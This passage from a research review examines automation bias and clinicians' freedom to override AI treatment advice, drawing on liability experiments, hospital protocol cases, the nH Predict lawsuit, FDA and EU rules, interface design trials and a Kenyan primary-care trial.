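In an earlier experiment, the same team studied a case in which the AI also missed the bleed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 56.3 percent of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist worked without AI, and 50 percent did when AI also found nothing. Chance could explain the difference (P = 0.33), so agreeing with a mistaken AI gave the radiologist little or no protection.

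Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third when they also learned the AI's false omission rate, the proportion of its "nothing found" results that are wrong. They may have reasoned that if a system that rarely misses a bleed missed this one, it must have been hard to see. Bernstein also describes an "AI penalty" for radiologists who miss something the AI found.

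In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. When the system had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not similarly protect the doctor.

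Software built to follow guidelines nearly always recommends standard treatment. A doctor who accepts its advice is therefore doing what these participants judged leniently, even if the advice turns out to be wrong for the patient. A doctor who has good reason to deviate from the guideline and does so is also rejecting the software's advice.

These experiments are only a rough guide to real trials. Participants read a short description and did not hear lawyers argue over whether the doctor had a good reason. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, either. But doctors can only guess what a jury would think, and their guesses may affect their decisions more than actual verdicts do.

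### Hospital rules and workload

Nurses usually have less freedom than doctors to reject an alert. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An AI system had flagged one of her patients for sepsis, and she was sure the alert was wrong. It responded to his high white blood cell count, which his leukaemia could have caused without an infection. The hospital's rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert. Beebe could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she said she faced disciplinary action if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood for testing, and he did not have sepsis.

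In 2025 the Associated Press described a more dangerous case at a Dignity Health hospital in Henderson, Nevada. The computer system flagged a new emergency patient for sepsis, and the protocol required the nurse, Adam Hart, to give a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. Hart realised the patient was on dialysis. Failing kidneys cannot get rid of much extra fluid, which can build up in the lungs. Hart raised this with the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the protocol anyway. The patient received a slow infusion instead only because a nearby doctor intervened.

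Both accounts come from the nurses themselves, and Beebe was also a union representative at her hospital. Two cases cannot establish how often this happens, but they do show that a rule can be sensible for one step of a protocol and dangerous for the next. A sepsis alert that is usually wrong can still justify a blood test, which carries little risk, but not a large dose of fluid for a patient on dialysis.

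A hospital protocol can also be stricter than the guideline it is based on. The usual fluid dose for sepsis is 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, but the 2021 international sepsis guideline only suggests this dose because the evidence is weak. If a hospital turns the suggestion into an instruction, a nurse at the bedside can't tell from the protocol that the guideline panel left room for discretion.

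Hospitals have reasons to be strict about sepsis. It can kill within hours, and staff who have seen many false alarms may ignore a true one. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, also collects data on how often US hospitals complete a set of sepsis steps on time. Its measure allows some justified deviations, such as giving less fluid if a doctor records why, but a nurse who first sees a reason to give less still has to find a doctor who agrees.

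Heavy workloads can lead clinicians to defer to AI, just as a rule can. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that companies describe their tools as decision support, while clinicians under pressure to be productive use them for "decision substitution". They add that if nobody could assess the basis for a recommendation in the time available, the software is making the decision, whatever the company calls its tool. They did not measure how often this happens. Their argument suggests that hospitals could check whether their staffing leaves clinicians enough time to disagree with the software. A radiologist whose employer expects a certain number of scans per hour may not have time to read each one twice, even if a jury would prefer it.

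### The dispute over nH Predict

An insurer can make a recommendation hard to refuse without ordering the patient's doctor to follow it. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the US government pays for to cover people on Medicare. They often pay for a stay in a nursing facility after an injury or operation, but only as long as the patient needs skilled care. If the plan decides the stay should end, the doctor can still recommend staying, but the patient has to appeal or pay.

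UnitedHealth, the largest company in this market, owns naviHealth, which developed the nH Predict tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, written by a critic of the insurance industry, says the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. After Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

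Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth unlawfully denied care by using nH Predict in place of medical professionals. They also allege that about 90 percent of the denials patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. The 90 percent figure covers only appealed denials, though social media posts have called it an error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those appeals are weak evidence about the other 99,800 denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some may supply new evidence. But if so few people appeal, most wrongful denials will go uncorrected.

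The pressure on staff is a separate allegation. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that internal documents set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. Even if the goal applied to an average over 20 such patients, it would allow only four extra days in total, and one patient who needed an extra week would exceed that.

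In an example from Janhonen and colleagues, an algorithm may classify a patient who cannot walk on level ground as fit to go home with physiotherapy, because the record does not show that the patient's building has stairs and no lift. A care coordinator who knows about the stairs has good reason to depart from the prediction, but would miss the target by doing so.

Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, who said that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. If that is right, the prediction is ordinary decision support. But the target that STAT reported could have made the prediction determine coverage in practice, without any formal change to the tool's role.

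Since January 2024, a federal regulation has required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's circumstances, including their medical history, their doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Medicare's administrators explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but may not end the stay based on that prediction alone. The regulation took effect too late to apply to Lokken, and it is hard for outsiders to enforce, because a reviewer who always agrees with the prediction can still sign a form stating that they considered the patient's notes.

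The judge dismissed several claims in the lawsuit because federal law overrides them, but allowed the claims that UnitedHealth broke its own contracts. Its plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge required the company to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations. She did not require it to produce the tool's source code, data or underlying medical guidelines. The case may therefore reveal more about how employees used the predictions than about how the tool calculates them.

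The order also cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, though the company may have changed other policies in the same period.

No court has yet decided whether the tool replaced doctors. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the request came too late. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

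### What the FDA expects clinicians to review

In the United States, software that advises on treatment can count as a medical device, and the FDA may then require evidence before a company sells it. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and, like most FDA guidance, is not binding.

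Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

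Much guideline-following software could meet these conditions. For example, a program that lists treatment options for atrial fibrillation in order of priority would meet the third (FDA, 2026). For exempt software, a clinician's review replaces the agency's. If the clinician cannot realistically refuse the advice, its safety may go unchecked.

The FDA links the fourth condition to automation bias, which it says gets worse in urgent situations because the user has no time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore does not qualify for the exemption. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate treatment would presumably be too urgent to qualify, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not defined "time critical".

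To make a review possible, the FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language how the software works, which data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information and identify its sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version. An LLM that names the wrong guideline, as the models tested on CPGBench usually did, would give the doctor little to review.

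Under the guidance, software that offers only one recommendation does not strictly meet the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. However, a program can wrongly present an option as the only appropriate one, as the anticoagulant program would with the drug for the man with four falls.

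The fourth condition also depends on what the company intends the software to let users do. A product can provide all the recommended information and still be used in a clinic where nobody has time to read it. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but its guidance does not govern how hospitals staff their clinics or what rules they set for overriding alerts.

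### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law deals more directly with a clinician's freedom to disagree. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to override an alert arguably lacks that authority, though a hospital could reply that the doctor is the overseer.

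These requirements do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were due to take effect for these devices on 2 August 2027, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Even then, they will not cover all medical software, because simple devices that makers certify themselves do not count as high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

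Article 14 may never apply to medical devices in its present form. The European Commission has proposed a reform of the device laws. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the reform would exempt medical AI from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could later reinstate some of them. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the device laws. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament should vote between 14 and 17 December and would then negotiate with the member states.

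### Whether these pressures reward good judgement

The mock-juror experiments allow an estimate of how far fear of liability might push a doctor towards agreeing with the software. Suppose the doctor of the man with four falls thinks withholding the anticoagulant is right with probability *p*, and that either mistake would harm him equally. The patient is better off if she overrides the software whenever *p* is above 0.50.

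If jurors judged her as they judged the radiologists, 75 percent would find against her if she wrongly overrode the software, and 50 percent if she wrongly followed it. Overriding is then safer for her only if 0.75 × (1 − *p*) is less than 0.50 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that overriding is correct, so *p* must be above 0.60. A doctor who was 55 percent sure that she should override would protect herself by prescribing a drug that she thinks the patient is better off without.

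If she had recorded her own opinion before seeing the advice, and jurors gave her the same credit as the radiologist who read the scan twice, the 75 percent would fall to 53 percent and the threshold to about 0.51. Her interests and the patient's would then nearly coincide. The calculation combines two experiments about missed bleeds and applies them to a drug, so the exact thresholds mean little. But it suggests that liability need not favour agreeing with the AI if doctors can show how they reached their decisions.

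Pressure from employers and insurers is harder to correct because they often measure agreement itself. A computer can count how many nurses followed the sepsis protocol, or compare the length of a stay with the projected number of days. But someone has to read the case to find out whether a departure was justified, as Konijnendijk and colleagues did with the child abuse records. Hart's objection to the fluids would have counted as a failure to comply under the automated measure, but as good care in a case review.

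## Designs that help clinicians judge when to rely on the system

To prevent harm, clinicians need help judging a recommendation before they act on it. A case review can show that a clinician was right to reject a recommendation, but only after the patient has had the treatment or gone without it. Researchers have tested warning clinicians about doubtful advice, withholding it, showing how well the system does on similar cases, changing whether the clinician or the system gives an opinion first, and explaining the advice. Most of the experiments concern diagnosis, and some did not involve clinicians, so they are indirect evidence about treatment advice based on guidelines.

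### A traffic light on each recommendation

Qazi's group found that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice misled physicians trained to use LLMs, and then tested a remedy. Their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), involved 72 physicians with similar training. Each diagnosed six vignettes and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained clinically significant errors.

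The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the recommendations alone or with two additions. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a red, orange or green light.

Three LLMs each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software used the average to set the colour of the light. The trial's registration lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them had also produced the advice. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100 percent, and orange in between. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90 percent, for example, ratings of 95, 90 and 70 would average 85 and produce a red light.

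Physicians who saw the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged over all six vignettes. If the whole gain came from the three vignettes with planted errors, it was about 15 points on those. But the average could also include a loss on some vignettes, because physicians might have caught more errors while rejecting some good recommendations. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

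Other LLMs can probably detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. A model rating an altered recommendation may notice the error because its own answer would have been different. But Zhang and colleagues' test on cancer guidelines showed that LLMs share many of their natural errors, so raters with the same gaps might approve a wrong answer. They might also give a green light to an anticoagulant for the man with four falls, since the guideline recommends it.

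### When the warning is wrong

A signal that is sometimes wrong could make doctors less careful about the errors it misses. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested misleading signals on 184 members of the public. Participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence.

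The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its correct answers were labelled high-confidence and its wrong answers low-confidence. When the labels were reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points. Participants tended to accept wrong advice labelled high-confidence and to reject correct advice labelled low-confidence.

A warning light that misses too many errors can lead doctors to accept more wrong recommendations than they would without it. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong recommendations and doctors with no light accept 50 of them, about the share that participants accepted in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment. Suppose also that with a light, doctors accept 20 percent of the wrong recommendations marked red but 80 percent of those marked green, because green reassures them. If the light marks 60 of the 100 red, doctors accept 44 (12 red and 32 green), slightly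 fewer than with no light. If it marks only 40 red, they accept 56 (8 red and 48 green).

Showing how certain the system is can also make users doubt good advice. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 US pharmacists to check photographs of filled medicine bottles against a reference image. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI. The AI showed half of the pharmacists only whether features such as colour and shape matched. The other half also saw a chart of how certain the AI was.

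| Correct decisions by pharmacists | No AI | AI without the chart | AI with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rightly approved the bottle | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI wrongly approved the bottle | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AI rightly rejected the bottle | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI wrongly rejected the bottle | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Across all bottles, pharmacists with AI were right 94.2 percent of the time without the chart and 93.1 percent with it. In the second row, they made 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the chart and 23 without it. This is weak evidence that the chart protected them from wrong approvals, because each pharmacist saw only two such bottles with AI.

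The increase in wrongful rejections, shown in the first row, is based on many more decisions. For every 1,000 bottles that the AI correctly approved, pharmacists would reject 59 with the chart and 8 without it. Lester and colleagues prefer unnecessary double checks to giving a patient the wrong drug.

### Withholding doubtful advice

A system can also hide doubtful advice and leave the decision to the clinician, a method called selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states, using vignettes about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. This condition can result from pneumonia, heart failure, COPD or a combination of these. Clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart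 failure and steroids for COPD.

Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with an AI model that scored the likelihood of each disease. One group saw every score. For the other group, the software replaced doubtful scores with a message that the model "defers to you". Clinicians in this second group first had to confirm they understood that the message did not mean the patient was free of the disease. The results below cover only decisions where the software classified the AI's score as doubtful.

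| | No AI | Doubtful scores shown | Doubtful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented the increase in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong scores, and 11 percentage points more often than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, or that the diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily. For example, a doctor who sees a high score for COPD and no score for heart failure may give steroids and forget the diuretic.

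Clinicians always treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the misses with AI. With AI, the share of treatments missed rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 points among the others. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

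The software in this experiment was also unrealistically good at finding errors. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong score, along with a few correct ones. A real system has to estimate which scores are wrong, so some wrong scores will stay on the screen.

When software that follows a guideline withholds advice, it could give the reason. A message that the guideline's trials excluded patients with angina would direct the doctor's attention to the patient's heart, while "the model defers to you" gives the doctor nothing to check. Jabbour and colleagues did not test messages that gave reasons.

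### Accuracy on similar cases

A system can show how often it has been right about similar patients, instead of giving one overall accuracy figure. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a non-medical task with 272 US adults recruited online. The participants, who were not clinicians, read a few facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and guessed whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year.

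Participants who worked without AI were right 78.0 percent of the time. Those who saw the AI's prediction scored 79.0 percent, and those who also learned that it was 80 percent accurate scored 79.6 percent, but neither group did significantly better than people without AI. Participants who saw the AI's confidence in each prediction scored 82.5 percent, and those who saw its accuracy for similar people scored 81.5 percent. Both of these groups did significantly better than people without AI.

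The researchers trained a second model to predict where the AI made mistakes. This model sorted people into groups by their characteristics, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for people in the same group. A hospital could do the same for, say, women over 75 with kidney disease.

The gain came mainly from participants following correct predictions more often. For wrong predictions, the effects roughly cancelled out. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the accuracy for similar people had about 45 percent lower odds of following a wrong prediction when that accuracy was suitably low, but nearly 90 percent higher odds when it was misleadingly high. Confidence scores had similar effects.

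*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later paper by the same team, recommends this kind of information for medical systems. It describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The experiment does not support that claim, because in those cases participants who saw this information followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction.

A hospital would also need enough similar patients. If a system was right for 16 of 20, its accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. The software can group patients only by what it has on record. If the man's four falls appear only in a nurse's note, the software may show its accuracy for robust men of his age. Someone also has to decide which past recommendations were right. If the hospital uses the guideline as the standard, the accuracy figure will be high even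 for patients whom the guideline does not fit.

### Who gives an opinion first

Pardoux and Kerasidou want clinicians to enter their own opinion before they see any advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse among 70 US physicians. A version of GPT-4, instructed to work as a collaborator, listed possible diagnoses and next steps, then compared its analysis with the physician's and criticised both. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other 43 answered first with their usual resources and could then revise their answers.

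Physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 85 percent. Those who saw it second scored 75 percent before seeing it and 82 percent after. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. For the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

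These results do not show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI alone scored 87 percent, well above the unaided physicians, so anything that made them follow it more would tend to raise their scores. The researchers did not plant errors, which would have tested whether forming an opinion first protects physicians from bad advice. Even with this accurate system, physicians in the second group scored lower on the diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases after seeing its advice, and higher in 52.

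When physicians answered first, their answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the physician had gone first, but in only 3 percent when the AI had. The model had instructions to disregard the physician's answer but did not always follow them. A physician could then mistake a repetition of her own opinion for independent confirmation. Developers could prevent this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and showing her the result only after she has answered.

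Clinicians who have already made up their minds may also be hard to persuade. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* looked at dermatologists who could revise their answers after seeing AI advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10 percent). When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86 percent) and switched to a wrong one in the other 82. Answering before seeing the advice is one possible reason they rarely corrected their mistakes, but they may also have distrusted the AI.

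### Explanations

An explanation can help a doctor find the system's mistake, but it can also make the mistake more convincing, especially if the doctor cannot check the reasons. In 2023, Jabbour's team reported in *JAMA* that highlighting the parts of an X-ray that influenced a biased model did not protect clinicians from its errors.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), tested written explanations with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One of the four groups worked without AI. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

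| | Little or no explanation | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| How often they followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Radiologists who read this reasoning were somewhat more willing to follow the LLM's correct diagnoses, but they followed wrong ones about as often as radiologists who received little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues nonetheless conclude that such reasoning helps doctors identify the LLM's errors.

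Clinicians shown step-by-step reasoning also received better advice, because GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. In the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning brought no significant benefit, but a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured it.

The list of five diagnoses had the worst effect on errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list seems complete, so doctors stop looking for diagnoses that are not on it. Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment is consistent with this. Pardoux and Kerasidou's display of compliant and non-compliant options would carry this risk whenever it omitted the right treatment.

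Clinicians can check guideline-based advice most easily when its explanation lists the patient facts the system used. For example, a system might recommend a beta agonist for a patient with COPD and angina. If the explanation lists "COPD, worse symptoms, no heart disease recorded", the doctor can see at once that the angina is missing. A long, fluent account of the benefits of beta agonists would not reveal the omission.

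### Comparing the designs

The right design depends on whether clinicians more often accept bad advice or reject good advice. A hospital whose doctors accept nearly everything an LLM recommends might try traffic lights, or have doctors record their own opinion first. Those designs would help little with doctors who already dismiss 99 percent of allergy alerts, who need fewer false alarms or advice they can adjust.

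| Design | Error it may reduce | Error it may increase | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Following wrong advice | Following wrong advice that the light misses, or rejecting good advice marked red | Moderate: one randomised trial with 72 physicians, using planted errors |
| Chart of the AI's certainty | Following wrong advice | Rejecting correct advice | Weak: 30 pharmacists, with very few wrong approvals |
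| Withholding doubtful advice | Giving unneeded treatment | Missing needed treatment, compared with working without AI | Moderate: 259 clinicians, but an unrealistically good filter |
| Accuracy on similar cases | Rejecting correct advice | Following wrong advice when the figure is misleadingly high | Weak for medicine: 272 members of the public guessing incomes |
| Clinician gives an opinion first | Following wrong advice | Rejecting correct advice | Weak: 70 physicians, no planted errors and no clear overall difference between the orders |
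| Step-by-step explanation | Rejecting correct advice | Following wrong advice, though the radiologists did not do so more often | Moderate: 101 radiologists, but partly better advice |
| List of possible diagnoses | None shown | Following wrong advice | Moderate: the same 101 radiologists |

None of these experiments tested advice that followed a guideline correctly but was wrong for the patient. A researcher could test this by giving doctors vignettes like that of the man with four falls, mixed with vignettes of similar patients for whom the guideline's advice is right. A good system design would lead doctors to override the advice when it is wrong for the patient without making them override it when it is right.

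## When deferring to the system is justified

A clinician who reviews a system's recommendations corrects some mistakes and introduces others. When she introduces more than she corrects, her patients would be better off if she deferred to the system.

### How many wrong overrides cancel the benefit

In a hypothetical example, a system advises on 1,000 patients, of whom 900 fit the guideline and 100 do not. It is right for 95 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, so it gives 855 + 30 = 885 right recommendations and 115 wrong ones. A clinician who corrects 60 percent of the errors gains 69 right decisions. But if she also overrides more than 69 of the 885 right recommendations, or about 7.8 percent, her patients do worse than those of a colleague who follows every recommendation.

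Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the clinician replaces with the right treatment, and *f* the share of right ones that she overrides. Reviewing the advice improves decisions only if

*c* × (1 − *a*) > *f* × *a*

The more accurate the system, the fewer of its correct recommendations a clinician can override before she adds more errors than she removes. If she corrects 60 percent of the system's errors, that limit is about 26 percent of correct recommendations when the system is right 70 percent of the time, and about 0.6 percent when it is right 99 percent of the time.

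Choudhury and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how well clinicians judge a system's recommendations. Participants rejected half of the wrong recommendations and 16 percent of the correct ones. Even if every rejected error had led to the right treatment, they would have been more accurate than the system only if it was right less than about 76 percent of the time. Most participants were nurses doing an unfamiliar task, so doctors working in their own field may well do better.

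When mistakes differ in harm, each side of the condition needs a weight:

*c* × (1 − *a*) × harm of following wrong advice > *f* × *a* × harm of rejecting right advice

In the invented example, if following wrong advice does twice as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the clinician can override up to 15.6 percent of the correct recommendations. If rejecting correct advice does three times as much harm as following wrong advice, the limit falls to 2.6 percent. The second case may be closer to anticoagulants for patients at high risk of stroke, since the benefit usually far outweighs the risk of bleeding. A doctor could therefore be justified in overriding some kinds of recommendation much more often than others.

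These limits assume that she reviews all 1,000 patients in the same way. Among the 900 who fit the guideline, she gains 27 right decisions by correcting 60 percent of the 45 errors, but she loses as many if she wrongly overrides 3.2 percent of the right recommendations. Among the other 100, she corrects 42 errors and the system makes only 30 right recommendations, so she comes out ahead even if she overrides all 30. She should mostly defer to the system for the first group and use her own judgement for the second.

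The hard part is telling exceptions from typical patients. Suppose the doctor recognises 80 of the 100 exceptions and, working alone, treats 70 percent of any group of patients correctly. She gets 56 of those 80 right, while the system would have got 24 right, a gain of 32. Each typical patient she mistakes for an exception has a 70 percent chance of the right treatment instead of 95 percent. She could make that mistake with 128 of the 900 typical patients before the gain disappeared. Meehl's and Grove's findings about experts and formulas give reason to suspect that many doctors see exceptions too often, but this approach leaves them a fair margin for error.

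### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Two studies examined a system whose advice clinicians were free to follow or ignore in ordinary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. As an officer fills in the record, GPT-4o, which is instructed to follow Kenyan national guidelines, reads the entries and returns a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. The officer must acknowledge a red signal but can leave the decision unchanged.

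Penda had tried fixed rules first. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year of Penda introducing decision trees for some common conditions, alongside other efforts to improve care. Large gaps remained in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment because the trees covered few of the situations officers met.

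Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of their patients reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

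A team that included three of the same researchers then tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used the LLM, in a randomised trial funded by the Gates Foundation (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the LLM. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the LLM and 2.0 percent of the others.

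After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure with the LLM were 0.77 times the odds without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because some clinics contributed very unequally to the two groups, including one that supplied 329 patients to the LLM group and 24 to the other. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it makes a large benefit unlikely but provides little evidence about a small one.

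The records did improve. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the LLM as without it.

### Why better decisions may not show in outcomes

Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A better prescription for a cold changes the patient's record but not how long they are ill.

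Detecting an effect on rare outcomes also takes a very large trial. Suppose that treatment fails in 20 of every 1,000 patients and that treatment errors cause half of those failures. If the tool prevents 13 percent of the errors, as in Korom and colleagues' study, it prevents about 1.3 failures per 1,000 patients, and the failure rate falls from 2.0 to 1.87 percent. A trial would need about 350,000 patients to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. For hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer still, the researchers estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients, and they decided against extending the trial.

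Alternatively, the notes may have improved more than the care. Officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, so a reviewer might credit them with reasoning that had little effect on what they did. Antibiotic prescribing for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure did not measurably change. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the LLM's cost of 4 cents, but this finding came from an analysis the researchers added afterwards.

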